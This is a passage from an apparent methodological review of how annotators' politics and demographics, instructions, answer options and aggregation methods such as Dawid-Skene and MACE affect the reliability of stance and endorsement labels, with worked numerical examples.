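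Van der Velden and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read statements by political parties and said whether the party was in favour, against or taking no stance. Some saw a specific statement, such as that Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult, and others saw a vague one, such as that Republicans say many immigrants are crossing the border. Half of the conditions replaced the party's name with "X". The researchers measured each person's distance from the party on an 11-point left–right scale and expected people further from the party to misread its stance more often.

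Overall, ideological distance had no effect in the United States and almost none in the Netherlands, where the coefficient was 0.002. Even if that is the change per point of the scale, the most distant person would be only 2 percentage points more likely to be correct than the closest. For specific statements, nearly everyone chose the expected answer. Three other measures of ideology also gave no evidence of bias.

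Distance mattered slightly more for vague statements, though the effect depends on which answers count as correct. Under a strict rule that accepted only "no stance", Dutch participants' accuracy rose from about 30% to 40% as their distance from the party grew. Under a lenient rule that accepted either side for most vague statements, Americans' accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points with distance. Both results fit the idea that people are slightly less likely to read a position into a vague statement when they are far from the party that made it. But one of the Dutch measures showed the opposite, so this tendency is uncertain.

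The wording had a much larger effect than the reader's ideology. Participants were 45 percentage points less likely to be correct about a vague statement than a specific one when they saw the party's name, and 30 points less likely when "X" replaced it. Hiding the name helped with vague statements but didn't reduce the effect of ideology, which was already close to zero. The claim in the paper's abstract that ideology can interfere with judgements of stance is stronger than these results support.

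### Judging arguments from one's own side

Party differences were larger when people decided whether a statement was an argument at all. In *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) gave 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans a definition of an argument and asked them to rate statements from 0 (definitely not an argument) to 1 (definitely an argument). The statements included claims that a higher minimum wage would help lift people out of poverty and that abortion is morally unacceptable.

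In the larger of the two experiments, Democrats gave arguments for Democratic positions an average score of 0.72, and Republicans gave them 0.62. Democrats gave arguments for Republican positions an average of 0.44, and Republicans gave them 0.56. Each gap was about 0.36 standard deviations. In the smaller experiment, the gaps were about 0.28 and 0.15 standard deviations.

These figures exaggerate the effect of party on ordinary texts. The researchers began with 14 statements and analysed the four that had shown the largest party differences in a pilot study. They also averaged each person's ratings of two statements, which removes some random variation and so increases the standardised gap. Still, the experiment shows that people can apply the same written definition differently to their own side and the other side.

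The same participants then guessed how a group split evenly between the parties would rate the statements. In the larger experiment, the gap between the parties' median answers fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for Democratic arguments and from 0.14 to 0.01 for Republican ones. But the guesses for Democratic arguments were too low. They averaged just under 0.6, while the real average was about 0.67, because both parties expected Republicans to be more dismissive than they were.

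Sakketou, Lahnala and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating User Radicalization*, tested for a similar bias in stance labels. They asked annotators for their own views on eight topics, including abortion, guns and veganism, and compared these with the average stance each annotator had assigned to Reddit posts. They found no consistent relation. This is weak evidence that beliefs don't matter, because most of the annotators held favourable views on the topics, and an annotator's average also depends on which posts they read.

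### Demographics and labels for harmful content

Researchers have studied annotators' backgrounds more often for toxicity than for stance. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic than to call anti-Black language toxic, according to *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023). Such an annotator could label as many posts toxic as anyone else but choose different ones, so an annotator's average rate of "toxic" labels can be uninformative.

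For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 34 Mechanical Turk workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election, with three workers per post. Workers marked whether each post contained conspiracy claims, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. The association between workers' ideology and their labels, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, was 0.27 for speculation, just under 0.2 for hate speech and 0.06 for conspiracy claims. Workers further to the right labelled more posts as hate speech and slightly fewer as speculation.

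The significance tests treat about 3,000 judgements as independent, although they came from only 34 people. Three of the workers were Republicans, and only one was very conservative. If each worker has stable habits, dividing so few people into five ideological groups will produce differences between the groups by chance. On average, random groups of these sizes would account for about an eighth of the variation between workers. If personal habits accounted for 20% of the variance in a label, V would typically be about √(0.20/8), or 0.16, even if ideology had no effect. The association for speculation is well above 0.16, but the one for hate speech is not far from it.

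*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined labels of sexism in tweets. Surprisingly, gender and age made no significant difference. The odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white annotators, and 0.46 times as high for Latino annotators. For annotators from Africa, the odds ratio was 0.06.

The practical effect of these large ratios depends on the tweet. If a white annotator had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, odds 5.5 times as high would give a Black annotator an 85% chance. If the white annotator's chance were 2%, the Black annotator's would be 10%. In the study, the tweets themselves account for most of the variance in labels, while demographics and residual error together account for only 8%. A large difference between groups can also explain little of the overall variance if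 one group is small, and an estimate for a small group can depend on a few people.

### How much variation do demographics explain?

The table puts the results on a rough common scale, the share of variance in the labels that the annotators' traits explain. For Wang and colleagues, this share is the square of Cramér's V. For Jakobsen and colleagues, it is d²/(d² + 4), where d is the standardised gap and the formula assumes two groups of equal size. For Luo and colleagues and for van der Velden and colleagues, it comes from the percentage-point differences above.

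| Source | Label | Trait | Published effect | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Stance on global warming | Republican or not | Ratio of 1.05 | Under 0.1% |
| Van der Velden and colleagues | A party's stance | Distance from the party | Coefficient of 0.002 | About 0.1% or less |
| Jakobsen and colleagues | Argument or not | Democrat or Republican | Gaps of 0.05 to 0.12 | 0.6% to 3% |
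| Wang and colleagues | Conspiracy, hate speech and speculation | Ideology | V of 0.06 to 0.27 | 0.4% to 7% |
| *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* | Sexism | All recorded demographics | Odds ratios of 0.06 to 5.5 | At most 8% |

Even the largest of these shares leaves more than 90% of the variance to other causes. Individual annotators can still differ a great deal. When Luo and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with a consensus estimated without that annotator, the annotators appeared to fall into a high-agreement group and a low-agreement group. Even the high-agreement group matched the consensus only 71% of the time on average. So it matters who labels the statements, but their party is a weak predictor of the labels they will give.

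Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, trained models to predict individual annotators' labels without any demographic information, grouped similar predicted behaviour into clusters, and then checked who was in each cluster. In one of their datasets, 784 people had judged whether sentences from news articles were biased. The best-performing method produced 19 clusters, of which only seven differed clearly from the whole crowd in political make-up and only four in education. In other versions of the method, the share of politically distinctive clusters ranged from none to about a third. The result therefore depends heavily on the method, but in every version most clusters were politically mixed.

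Demographic effects may also fail to reappear with new annotators. *Who and What* (2026) split the annotators of D3CODE, an international collection of offensiveness labels, into two halves and looked for effects that held in both. The only annotator trait with such an effect by itself was "care", a score from a questionnaire about people's moral intuitions. About 40% of the effects that held in both halves were interactions between annotators' traits and features of the text. Another interaction, in which annotators in Egypt responded differently to the number of abusive words, held in only one half. A result such as the small gender effect in the climate study therefore needs replication before anyone corrects labels for it.

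Unsurprisingly, a measure of moral intuitions held up better than demographic traits. Age, gender and country are indirect clues to what someone believes, and people who share them often disagree. Researchers usually record demographics because they are easy to ask about, and then have to guess which beliefs or experiences explain a difference.

Demographics can also stand in for individual annotators. In tests on five datasets, Wan and colleagues found that a language model predicted disagreement better when it was given annotators' gender, ethnicity and education. But in a small pool, a description such as "age 32, liberal, white, woman" may nearly identify one worker. The model could then be learning that worker's habits, which would be a poor guide to other people who fit the description.

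Crowd workers also choose to take part, and researchers often then filter them for high approval ratings. Only 21% of the annotators in the climate study were Republicans and 37% were women. Republicans who do paid labelling online may read texts differently from Republicans who don't. If workers lose approval for labels that differ from the majority, filtering by approval could also remove some of the people whose readings would have revealed a difference between groups.

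### Experts and crowd workers

Sakketou and colleagues compared how experts and crowd workers labelled the stance of Reddit posts. Three expert annotators trained together on a small set of posts and discussed their disagreements. The first crowd workers had to pass a demanding test, but they agreed with one another much less than the experts did. The researchers then kept the workers whose labels were closest to the experts', and this group labelled the rest of the 3,526 posts. Its members agreed with one another more than the first crowd did, but still less than the experts.

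The selected workers' majority label was close to the experts' labels. For posts where annotators could infer a stance, agreement on which side the author took was "almost perfect" on the usual verbal scale for kappa. Overall agreement was lower but still "substantial"; it also covered the strength of the stance and posts with no inferable stance.

Some of this agreement arises because the researchers chose workers who agreed with the experts. The procedure is useful for extending the experts' way of labelling to more posts, but it can't show that the experts were right, because it would also exclude a worker who noticed something the experts had missed.

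Knowledge of the subject probably matters as well. The selected workers agreed least about Brexit, nuclear energy and capitalism, and Sakketou and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar politics and technical terms were the cause. But in the experiment by van der Velden and colleagues, people who knew more about politics chose the expected label more often in the Netherlands and less often in the United States. Someone who knows a party well may read its position into a vague statement, which counts as an error if the instructions require an explicit stance.

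Experts may also agree because they share a background. Van der Velden and colleagues point out that the people who set reference labels often work or study at universities. If they come from one end of the political spectrum, they can agree closely and still share a bias that none of them notices. Training and discussion make a team's labels more consistent, but may also spread one member's interpretation to the others.

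### Less sensitive to background, or less studied?

The two largest tests of stance in the table found almost no effect of annotators' politics, while some effects on harmful-content labels were much larger. This difference may be real, because annotators may judge whether a post is offensive by their own reaction to it, but to label stance they have to report what somebody else thinks. They can find a proposal repugnant and still recognise that the speaker supports it.

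Some of the gap, however, comes from study design. The two stance studies had hundreds or thousands of annotators, while Wang and colleagues had 34, so chance differences between individuals could inflate their estimates. The stance studies also used statements about well-known subjects, with a fixed target or a simple question about a party's position, and didn't test whether a reply endorses the post before it. Annotators of the Reddit posts had to infer more than 90% of the stances they recorded, which leaves more room for their beliefs to affect the label.

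Many stance datasets give no estimate of this effect. *StanceNakba Shared Task* (2026), which covers English and Arabic posts about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, acknowledges that annotators may bring cultural, political or linguistic biases. The team tried to limit these by using standard definitions and settling disagreements between annotators, but neither step would remove a bias that all the annotators share. The problem also seems to extend beyond toxicity. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) cites a wide-ranging analysis by Webb Williams and colleagues that found effects of partisanship and gender in both subjective and objective labelling tasks.

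The evidence therefore suggests that annotators' politics have little effect on their labels when a stance is explicit and its target is clear. It is less certain that this holds for implied endorsement, which researchers have tested much less. To compare endorsement labels fairly with toxicity labels, researchers would need to have a large, politically mixed group label the same replies for both, and to ask the annotators about their beliefs as well as their demographics.

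## How do instructions and answer options change stance labels?

Instructions can determine the label when the text alone does not, as with a headline shared without comment, a hint or a partial agreement. Two teams with different instructions can therefore label the same reply differently without either team misreading it.

### The SemEval-2016 questionnaire

Mohammad and colleagues print the questionnaire behind the SemEval-2016 stance labels in full. Annotators read a tweet and chose one of four answers: the tweeter supports the target, is against it, is neutral towards it, or gives no clue. Below "supports" came five possible reasons for choosing it, and "against" had a matching list:

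- The tweet explicitly supports the target.
- It supports someone or something aligned with the target.
- It opposes someone or something else, which implies support for the target.
- It takes no side, but contains information that implies support.
- It echoes somebody else's favourable view, as in a quote, news story or retweet, although the tweeter's own stance is unclear.

The second, third and fourth reasons let annotators infer stance indirectly. For example, with Donald Trump as the target, "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" is labeled "against". That is a sensible guess about the tweeter's opinion of Trump, and useful for tracking public opinion. It is less suitable as a label for endorsement or rejection, because the tweeter hasn't responded to any particular claim about Trump.

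Annotators relied on indirect inference more often for "against" labels than for "favor" labels. In answer to a second question, they said that the opinion in the tweet was about something other than the target for 26.5% of "against" tweets but only 5.1% of "favor" tweets. If the researchers had required an opinion about the target itself and labeled all other tweets "neither", the "against" share would have dropped from 49% to about 36%, and the "favor" share only from 25% to 24%. "Against" tweets would then have outnumbered "favor" tweets by 1.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. These figures are rough because annotators often disagreed about the second question.

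The fifth reason contradicts the answer it belongs to, since the answer is for tweets that let a reader infer support and the reason is for tweets that don't. It also treats reporting as endorsement, so a journalist who writes that the minister praised a law counts as a supporter of the law. This may have affected few labels. Annotators said that only 0.7% of the "favor" and "against" tweets expressed no opinion about anything, although they may have counted a quoted person's opinion as the tweeter's own.

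Annotators didn't record the reasons for their answers, so nobody can now remove the echoes from the "favor" class. For this kind of problem, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having annotators record the guideline they applied to each text. Researchers who disagreed with the echo rule could then drop the labels based on it without annotating the tweets again.

The last two answers separate neutrality from missing evidence. "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses" is neutral because it gives a balanced view, whereas a tweet about the weather gives no evidence of the writer's stance on her. Annotators chose "neutral" for less than 1% of the tweets, so Mohammad and colleagues merged the two answers into "neither". The merger lost little information there, but it could lose more with replies to a claim. "There's something to be said on both sides" and "What time does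 the match start?" would both be "neither", though only the first writer has considered the claim and declined to endorse it. Merging "ignore" with "comment", as in the French tweets, loses a similar distinction.

Annotators rated the instructions 4.4 out of 5 for clarity but matched the majority stance label only 73.1% of the time, so people can find instructions clear and still apply them differently.

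### Assigning debaters to a side

For the Internet Argument Corpus, Walker and colleagues had annotators assign each poster to one side of the debate or to "other". Average kappa was initially 0.25. The researchers then allowed "other" only as a last resort and screened annotators using questions with known answers. After these changes, average kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across topics.

Either change alone could produce a rise of this size. Suppose 40 of 100 posters clearly take a side, split evenly, and the other 60 are unclear. One annotator labels all 60 "other", while a second tosses a coin to choose a side for each. They agree on 40 posters, and kappa is 0.25. If the new instruction makes both annotators toss coins, they agree on about 70 posters and kappa rises to 0.40, even though neither understands the posters any better and both are now guessing on 60 of them.

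Screening could have the same effect for a better reason, because it removes careless workers. Suppose careful annotators have a kappa of 0.40 with one another, but a fifth of the workers answer at random. Both members of a pair are then careful 64% of the time, and the other pairs have an expected kappa of zero, so the average is about 0.26. Removing the careless workers raises it to 0.40. To separate the effects of wording and screening, researchers would need four groups of annotators, one for each combination of old or new wording with or without screening. Some topics evidently remained hard, since the lowest average was still below the original 0.25.

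Test questions used to screen workers can also inflate a published agreement coefficient if researchers leave them in the calculation. In *Benchmark Evaluation for Tasks with Highly Subjective Crowdsourced Annotations* (2022), crowd workers judged whether one sentence from a US election debate supported another, attacked it or did neither. The researchers removed anyone who scored below 80% on the test questions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43 with these questions included and 0.24 without them. There were only 103 test questions, but each received about 56 answers on average, compared with four for an ordinary pair. The remaining workers had to agree on most test questions because the researchers had kept only people who usually gave the expected answers.

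The same project dismissed workers who chose "support" for more than 60% of pairs or "attack" for more than 35%. Limits like these work as a hidden instruction about how common each label should be. They may catch people who always click the same button, but they also remove careful workers who interpret "support" broadly.

Instructions can also set a default for doubtful cases. In another survey, the researchers told workers to mark disagreement when they were unsure. A shared default makes workers more consistent, but this one records their uncertainty as the poster's disagreement.

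### Asking for a personal view or imposing a rule

Whether low agreement is a fault depends on the instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own reading, so the labels work like a survey of what people think, and disagreement is part of the result. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one view that the researchers have written down, so disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate.

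Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group judge whether the same 200 tweets were hateful.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

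The detailed guidelines produced the jump in kappa, presumably because they covered cases that the short definition left open. Telling people to apply criteria and giving them the short definition was not enough. The base rate doesn't explain the jump, since the published figures imply that the rarer label made up about 20% of judgements in the first two groups and 17% in the third.

The experiment was on hate speech, and stance labels may not change as much. A detailed guideline can specify how to label a retweet or a writer who likes half of a policy, but an annotator can't use it to determine whether an unknown writer was joking.

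The right kind of guideline for labeling endorsement depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know whether users will feel that a chatbot agreed with them needs descriptive labels from people like those users. Checking whether the chatbot's answers accept a false claim, under a fixed definition of acceptance, requires prescriptive labels. Annotators told only to "mark whether the reply agrees" have to choose between these tasks themselves, and their labels are poorly suited to either question.

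### Wording, order and layout

Changing a label's definition can change the ratings even when its name stays the same. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 Americans rated news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, participants read one of six definitions, which covered three concepts in a short and a long version. The average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Participants found all the definitions about equally clear.

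In a study by Wessel and colleagues, the length of the definition had no detectable effect on ratings of gender, political or context bias. But longer definitions of linguistic bias raised the average rating by 0.26, which is more than the largest gap between concepts for political bias (0.19) or context bias (0.21). Their conclusion that the concept matters and length hardly does therefore holds for the first three types of bias but not for linguistic bias.

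The definitions shifted the average ratings, but individual raters still disagreed. Among people who rated the same article under the same definition, alpha was 0.39 overall and 0.17 for linguistic bias. Longer definitions raised alpha only from 0.35 to 0.40. Together with the hate-speech experiment, this suggests that a few extra sentences of explanation do little to improve agreement, and that annotators need rulings on the difficult cases.

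Layout can change labels even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 annotators labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language under five randomly assigned layouts. With both questions on one screen, annotators marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive and 26.8% as hate speech. They used each label most often when they judged their whole batch for it before starting on the other, marking 59.0% of tweets as offensive and 33.5% as hate speech. Tiredness may explain part of this, because annotators made up to 50 judgements for the first label before starting on the second.

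The direction of such effects is hard to predict. Kern and colleagues found fewer offensive labels when the questions were on one screen instead of two, but they summarise an earlier experiment by Beck and others that found more (40.0% against about 35%). In both experiments, annotators labelled more tweets as hate speech when that question came first for each tweet, but the difference was 7.3 points in the earlier experiment and 1.4 in the later one. A team that collects toxicity and endorsement labels together should therefore test the order of its own questions, because a correction from another study may not apply.

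Those experiments used intrinsic labels. In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) studied a relational label, the logical link between two neighbouring sentences. For example, if one sentence says that senators assassinated Caesar and the next says that civil wars broke out, the wars may be a result of the assassination or simply another event. In one task, workers inserted a connecting phrase such as "in addition" or "consequently". In the other, they turned one sentence into a question that the other sentence answered. Ten workers labelled each of 1,200 sentence pairs in each task, and the choice of task made them favour certain relations. Some of the difference could come from the workers, since the researchers recruited and tested a separate group for each task.

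Instructions can also change how much annotators' backgrounds matter. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) gave 1,013 people one of four definitions of an argument, which ranged from requiring only an opinionated claim to requiring evidence. Differences between liberal and conservative men and women varied widely across the definitions, and the definitions' complexity didn't explain the variation. The very small party effect in the study of climate statements may therefore be specific to that study's instructions.

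Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also point to low agreement between the groups, but this is weaker evidence. Only one annotator from each group labeled each sentence under each definition, so agreement between groups can't be compared with agreement within a group. Two liberal women might have disagreed just as often as a liberal woman and a conservative man.

### When a stricter rule makes labels worse

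A rule can remove disagreement by excluding the cases that people find difficult. For example, annotators would probably be consistent if a guideline allowed "support" only for replies that state their agreement openly. But that rule would have excluded about three-quarters of the supporting responses in the SRQ corpus, because they were implicit.

Telling annotators which label to use when in doubt can similarly bias the count, even if it raises agreement. Suppose 10 of 100 replies clearly endorse a claim, 70 clearly don't, and 20 are unclear, of which the writers meant half as endorsements. If the rule is "when in doubt, mark no endorsement", two annotators agree on all 100 replies but count only 10 endorsements, half the true number. If they toss coins for the unclear replies instead, they agree on only about 90 replies, but each counts 20 endorsements on average.

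When annotators are unsure of a reply's stance, recording their doubt is better than choosing a label at random. Annotators for *SCRum-9* (2025), a multilingual collection of replies to rumours, gave each label a confidence score and had to choose a second label if the score was 3 or lower. Making the second label compulsory seems wise, since Pyatkin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which workers usually left out an optional one.

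A strict rule does no harm if it excludes only what the researchers don't need. The annotators of *AraStance* (2021) judged whether Arabic news articles agreed with a claim, disagreed with it, discussed it or were unrelated. In a pilot round, they confused "discuss" with both "agree" and "unrelated". The team then restricted "discuss" to articles about exactly the same event that take no clear position, and labeled articles about very similar events "unrelated". This rule is reasonable for fact-checking, because an article about a similar event can't show whether the original event happened, but it would be a poor choice for measuring sympathy with a cause.

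### A worked guideline for endorsement

A prescriptive guideline for endorsement can break the judgement into five steps. The sequence below is an example, and a team would have to measure its reliability before using it.

1. **Name the target.** Write out the claim or action as a sentence. If the post contains several, label each one separately.
2. **Does the reply address it?** A reply to the writer's feelings or to another point doesn't.
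3. **Do the speakers use their own voice?** If they only quote or report somebody, mark "reported".
4. **What do they accept or reject?** Record whether it is all of the target or only part of it.
5. **How strongly?** Separate firm acceptance from hedged acceptance.

A pilot study shows why the target has to be set before annotators label stance. In *Annotating Topics, Stance, Argumentativeness and Claims in Dutch Social Media Comments*, Bauwelinck and Lefever (2020) let three linguists choose or invent the topics, and aspects of topics, that 100 comments took a stance on. Depending on the pair of annotators, their labels matched completely on 11 to 30 comments. When the researchers ignored the targets and compared only the stances, the labels matched on 39 to 56. Part of that increase is automatic, because there was less to disagree about, but the free choice of targets clearly caused much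 of the disagreement.

The fourth step needs an option for partial agreement. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) gave annotators four labels for a pair of arguments from opposing sides: full agreement, partial agreement, disagreement, or no bearing on each other. People on opposite sides of a debate can share a premise, and annotators couldn't record that if they had to choose between "agree" and "disagree".

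The table applies the guideline to four replies to this post: "There have been three break-ins since the night shelter opened. Everyone who uses it is a criminal, and the council should close it." The claim about the shelter's users and the proposal to close the shelter are separate targets.

| Reply | "Everyone who uses it is a criminal" | "The council should close it" |
|---|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting. I can see why you're fed up." | Not addressed | Not addressed |
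| "You're right about the break-ins, but most people there have done nothing wrong." | Rejected | Not addressed |
| "The local paper says they've all got criminal records." | Reported | Not addressed |
| "It probably should close, yes." | Not addressed | Accepted, hedged |

The first reply is polite acknowledgement, since it accepts that the writer is upset but takes no position on the shelter. The second agrees with part of the post but rejects the insulting claim, so it would be partial agreement if the target were the whole post. An annotator who stopped at "You're right" might mark it as support. The fourth supports closing the shelter but doesn't mention the people who use it, so an overall label of "agree" would suggest that its writer had accepted the insult too. Separate labels for each target prevent this, much as Zhang's separate dimensions do.

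The third reply is the hardest to label. The echo rule in the SemEval questionnaire would count it as support, and the writer may well intend it that way, since people often cite a newspaper because they believe it. Labeling it "reported" leaves the question open, so researchers can decide later whether to count such replies as support.

Under one of the argument guidelines that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues used, annotators check whether "I think that [topic] because [statement]" sounds natural. Annotators could use a similar rule of thumb to check the fourth step for endorsement, adding "but I don't think so" to the reply, where "so" refers to the target. The first three replies can take this addition without contradiction, as in "The local paper says they've all got criminal records, but I don't think so", but the fourth can't. The test is easy to apply, but like any explicit-only rule,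 it would miss every hinted endorsement, because a writer can always take back a hint.

### The 2026 Weibo codebook

Lin and colleagues' codebook covers comments on corrections that Weibo users attach to misleading posts. The labels for stance towards the correction are "support", "question", "oppose" and "neutral/other", and toxicity is a separate yes-or-no label. The first step is a separate check of whether the comment responds to the correction. A shared topic, strong emotion or an insult isn't enough. A rhetorical question that rejects the correction counts as opposition. If two readings remain equally plausible, the label is "neutral/other".

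It differs from the worked guideline in three ways that affect endorsement. First, the check treats thanks as a response to the correction. That makes sense on Weibo, where someone who thanks a user for a correction has probably accepted it, but a chatbot's "Thanks for telling me" is often just politeness. Second, the rule about quoted insults has no counterpart for stance, so it is unclear from the codebook how to label a commenter who repeats a claim without adopting it. Third, the correction's conclusion and any action it calls for count as a single target. If the shelter post were the correction, "It probably should close, yes" would count as support for the whole post.

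When Lin and colleagues gave their small language model the refined instructions and similar labelled examples, its agreement with human labels rose by 19 percentage points for stance but by only half a point for toxicity. The examples may have contributed as much as the instructions, because the researchers added both together.

The codebook's main advantage for finding endorsements is that it labels toxicity and stance separately. An annotator would probably mark "Sadly, that's true of everyone there" as non-toxic because it contains no abuse of its own. But it accepts the claim that everyone at the shelter is a criminal, which only the stance label records.

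## Can more annotators or language models make stance labels reliable?

Careful readers will disagree about some replies even with a good codebook. Researchers usually collect several labels for each reply and combine them (aggregation), though they increasingly use a language model to label replies instead. Both methods can make labels more consistent, but neither corrects a misreading that all the annotators share.

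### Averaging several annotators

The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula in 1910 for the reliability of an average. If one annotator's labels have reliability ρ, the average of k annotators' labels has reliability

Rₖ = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

To see why, we can split the variation in one annotator's labels into a share ρ that comes from the texts and a share 1 − ρ that is the annotator's own error. Averaging the labels of k annotators leaves the first share unchanged and divides the second by k. The texts then account for ρ/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] of the variation in the average, which is the same formula.

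Krippendorff's alpha can stand in for ρ, at least approximately. The table starts from ToxiChat's alphas of 0.22 for stance and 0.42 for offensiveness.

| Annotators per comment | Stance | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

For offensiveness, ToxiChat's five workers per comment almost reach a reliability of 0.8, a common benchmark. Stance would need 15 workers per comment. These figures describe how closely a second group's average would track the first group's, so they apply to the share of workers who chose "agree". Turning that share into a single label loses some of the reliability gained by adding workers.

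Writing clearer instructions can be cheaper than hiring more coders. In Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three political scientists coded the same 100 texts under a vague codebook and then a clearer one, and alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. By the Spearman-Brown formula, getting the same improvement with the vague codebook would require averaging the labels of five coders.

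The formula assumes that annotators' errors are independent. Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.22 for stance comes from what the writers meant, and 0.07 from a misreading that every worker shares, such as taking dry jokes literally. Alpha can't separate the two, because both make workers agree. With 15 workers, the formula gives a reliability of 0.81, but only 0.55 of the variation in the average label reflects what the writers meant. That share can't rise above 0.68, however many workers the researchers add.

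### ToxiChat's two-vote rule

Baheti and colleagues labelled a comment as agreeing with an earlier one if at least two of the five workers said it did, which is less than a majority. They used the same rule for offensiveness. A low threshold makes sense for a rare label that individual workers often miss, but it also produces more false positives.

Suppose 80 of 1,000 replies really agree with an earlier comment, and each worker independently recognises half of these and wrongly marks 5% of the others as agreeing. The workers' alpha would be about 0.19, close to ToxiChat's.

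| Votes needed for "agree" | Real agreements found | False alarms | Share of "agree" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 65 | 21 | 76% |
| Three of five | 40 | 1 | 97% |

The two-vote rule is better for estimating how often people agree, since it gives 86 "agree" labels where the true number is 80, but a majority rule is better when each "agree" label must be right.

Baheti and colleagues checked the combined labels against an in-house annotator's careful labels for 40 threads. The F1 was 0.94 for stance and 0.91 for offensiveness, which they treat as an estimate of the highest F1 a classifier could reach.

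The meaning of the 0.94 depends on how the score treats neutral pairs. In the example above, the two-vote rule labels 964 of the 1,000 replies correctly, so an F1 calculated over all labels together would be 0.96, but the F1 for "agree" alone would be only 0.78. If the 0.94 is instead an average of separate scores for the three labels, it is much more impressive, but the "disagree" score would be based on very few cases. ToxiChat has about 40 neutral labels for every "disagree", so 400 pairs would include only about nine disagreements.

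The in-house annotator probably also shared the researchers' idea of what counts as agreement, and could have misread things the same way the workers did. The check is decent evidence that the combined labels usually match one careful reader's. It doesn't show that 94% of the "agree" labels are right, or that five other workers would have produced the same ones.

### Weighting annotators by their apparent accuracy

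A vote count treats a careful annotator and a careless one alike. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to combine several clinicians' judgements that estimates each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. Applied to stance, it works as follows:

1. Use the votes on each reply as provisional probabilities for its true label. Three votes in five for "agree" give "agree" a probability of 60%.
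2. Treating those probabilities as correct, estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator chooses each label when another one is true.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probabilities for every reply.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

In the third step, the probability that the true label is t is proportional to

πₜ × Πⱼ eⱼ(t, lⱼ),

where πₜ is the share of replies with label t, lⱼ is the label annotator j chose, and eⱼ(t, lⱼ) is the probability that annotator j chooses it when t is true.

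Suppose 10% of replies agree and the rest are neutral. Annotator A marks "agree" on 80% of the real agreements and 2% of the neutral replies. Annotators B and C each mark "agree" on 60% of the real agreements and 30% of the neutral replies. If B and C choose "agree" and A chooses "neutral", the majority label is "agree", but the method gives "agree" a probability of only 8%. If only A chooses "agree", the probability is 59%.

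MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses a simpler model. For each text, an annotator either knows the right label, with a probability called competence, or guesses according to a personal habit. The method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating who was guessing. If an annotator has a competence of 0.7 and nine in ten of their guesses are "neutral", their vote of "agree" multiplies the odds of "agree" by 24, while their vote of "neutral" multiplies the odds of "neutral" by only 3.6. Someone who always clicks "neutral" gets a competence near zero and has almost no influence.

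With three possible labels, Dawid and Skene's method has to estimate six numbers per annotator, while MACE estimates only three. MACE therefore needs fewer labels from each person, which helps in crowdsourcing, where many workers label only a few texts.

Both methods estimate each annotator's reliability from their agreement with the others, and both assume that annotators err independently given the true label. If four of five annotators regularly miss irony, the fifth will look careless. The methods also assume that each text has one right label, so an annotator who consistently reserves "support" for explicit statements will appear to make errors, even though that rule is defensible. Weighting works well against careless clicking, but much of the disagreement about stance is over where to draw the line between stance and no stance.

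### The cost of discarding disputed texts

Mohammad and colleagues applied a 60% agreement rule to the SemEval-2016 tweets, which removed 28% of them. The published agreement rates before and after filtering imply that annotators matched the majority label only about 51% of the time on the removed tweets.

They suggest that some of these tweets were vague or ungrammatical and that others had received poor labels from the crowd. The filter can't distinguish between the two. Removing the poorly labeled tweets is reasonable, but removing the vague ones makes the dataset easier than the material it came from.

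Tests on the remaining texts can then overstate how well a classifier performs. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained a classifier on posts that three workers had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. It matched the majority label on 80% of the unanimous posts, 58% of the disputed ones and 69% overall. Dropping the disputed posts from the test would have raised its score by 11 points without making the classifier any better.

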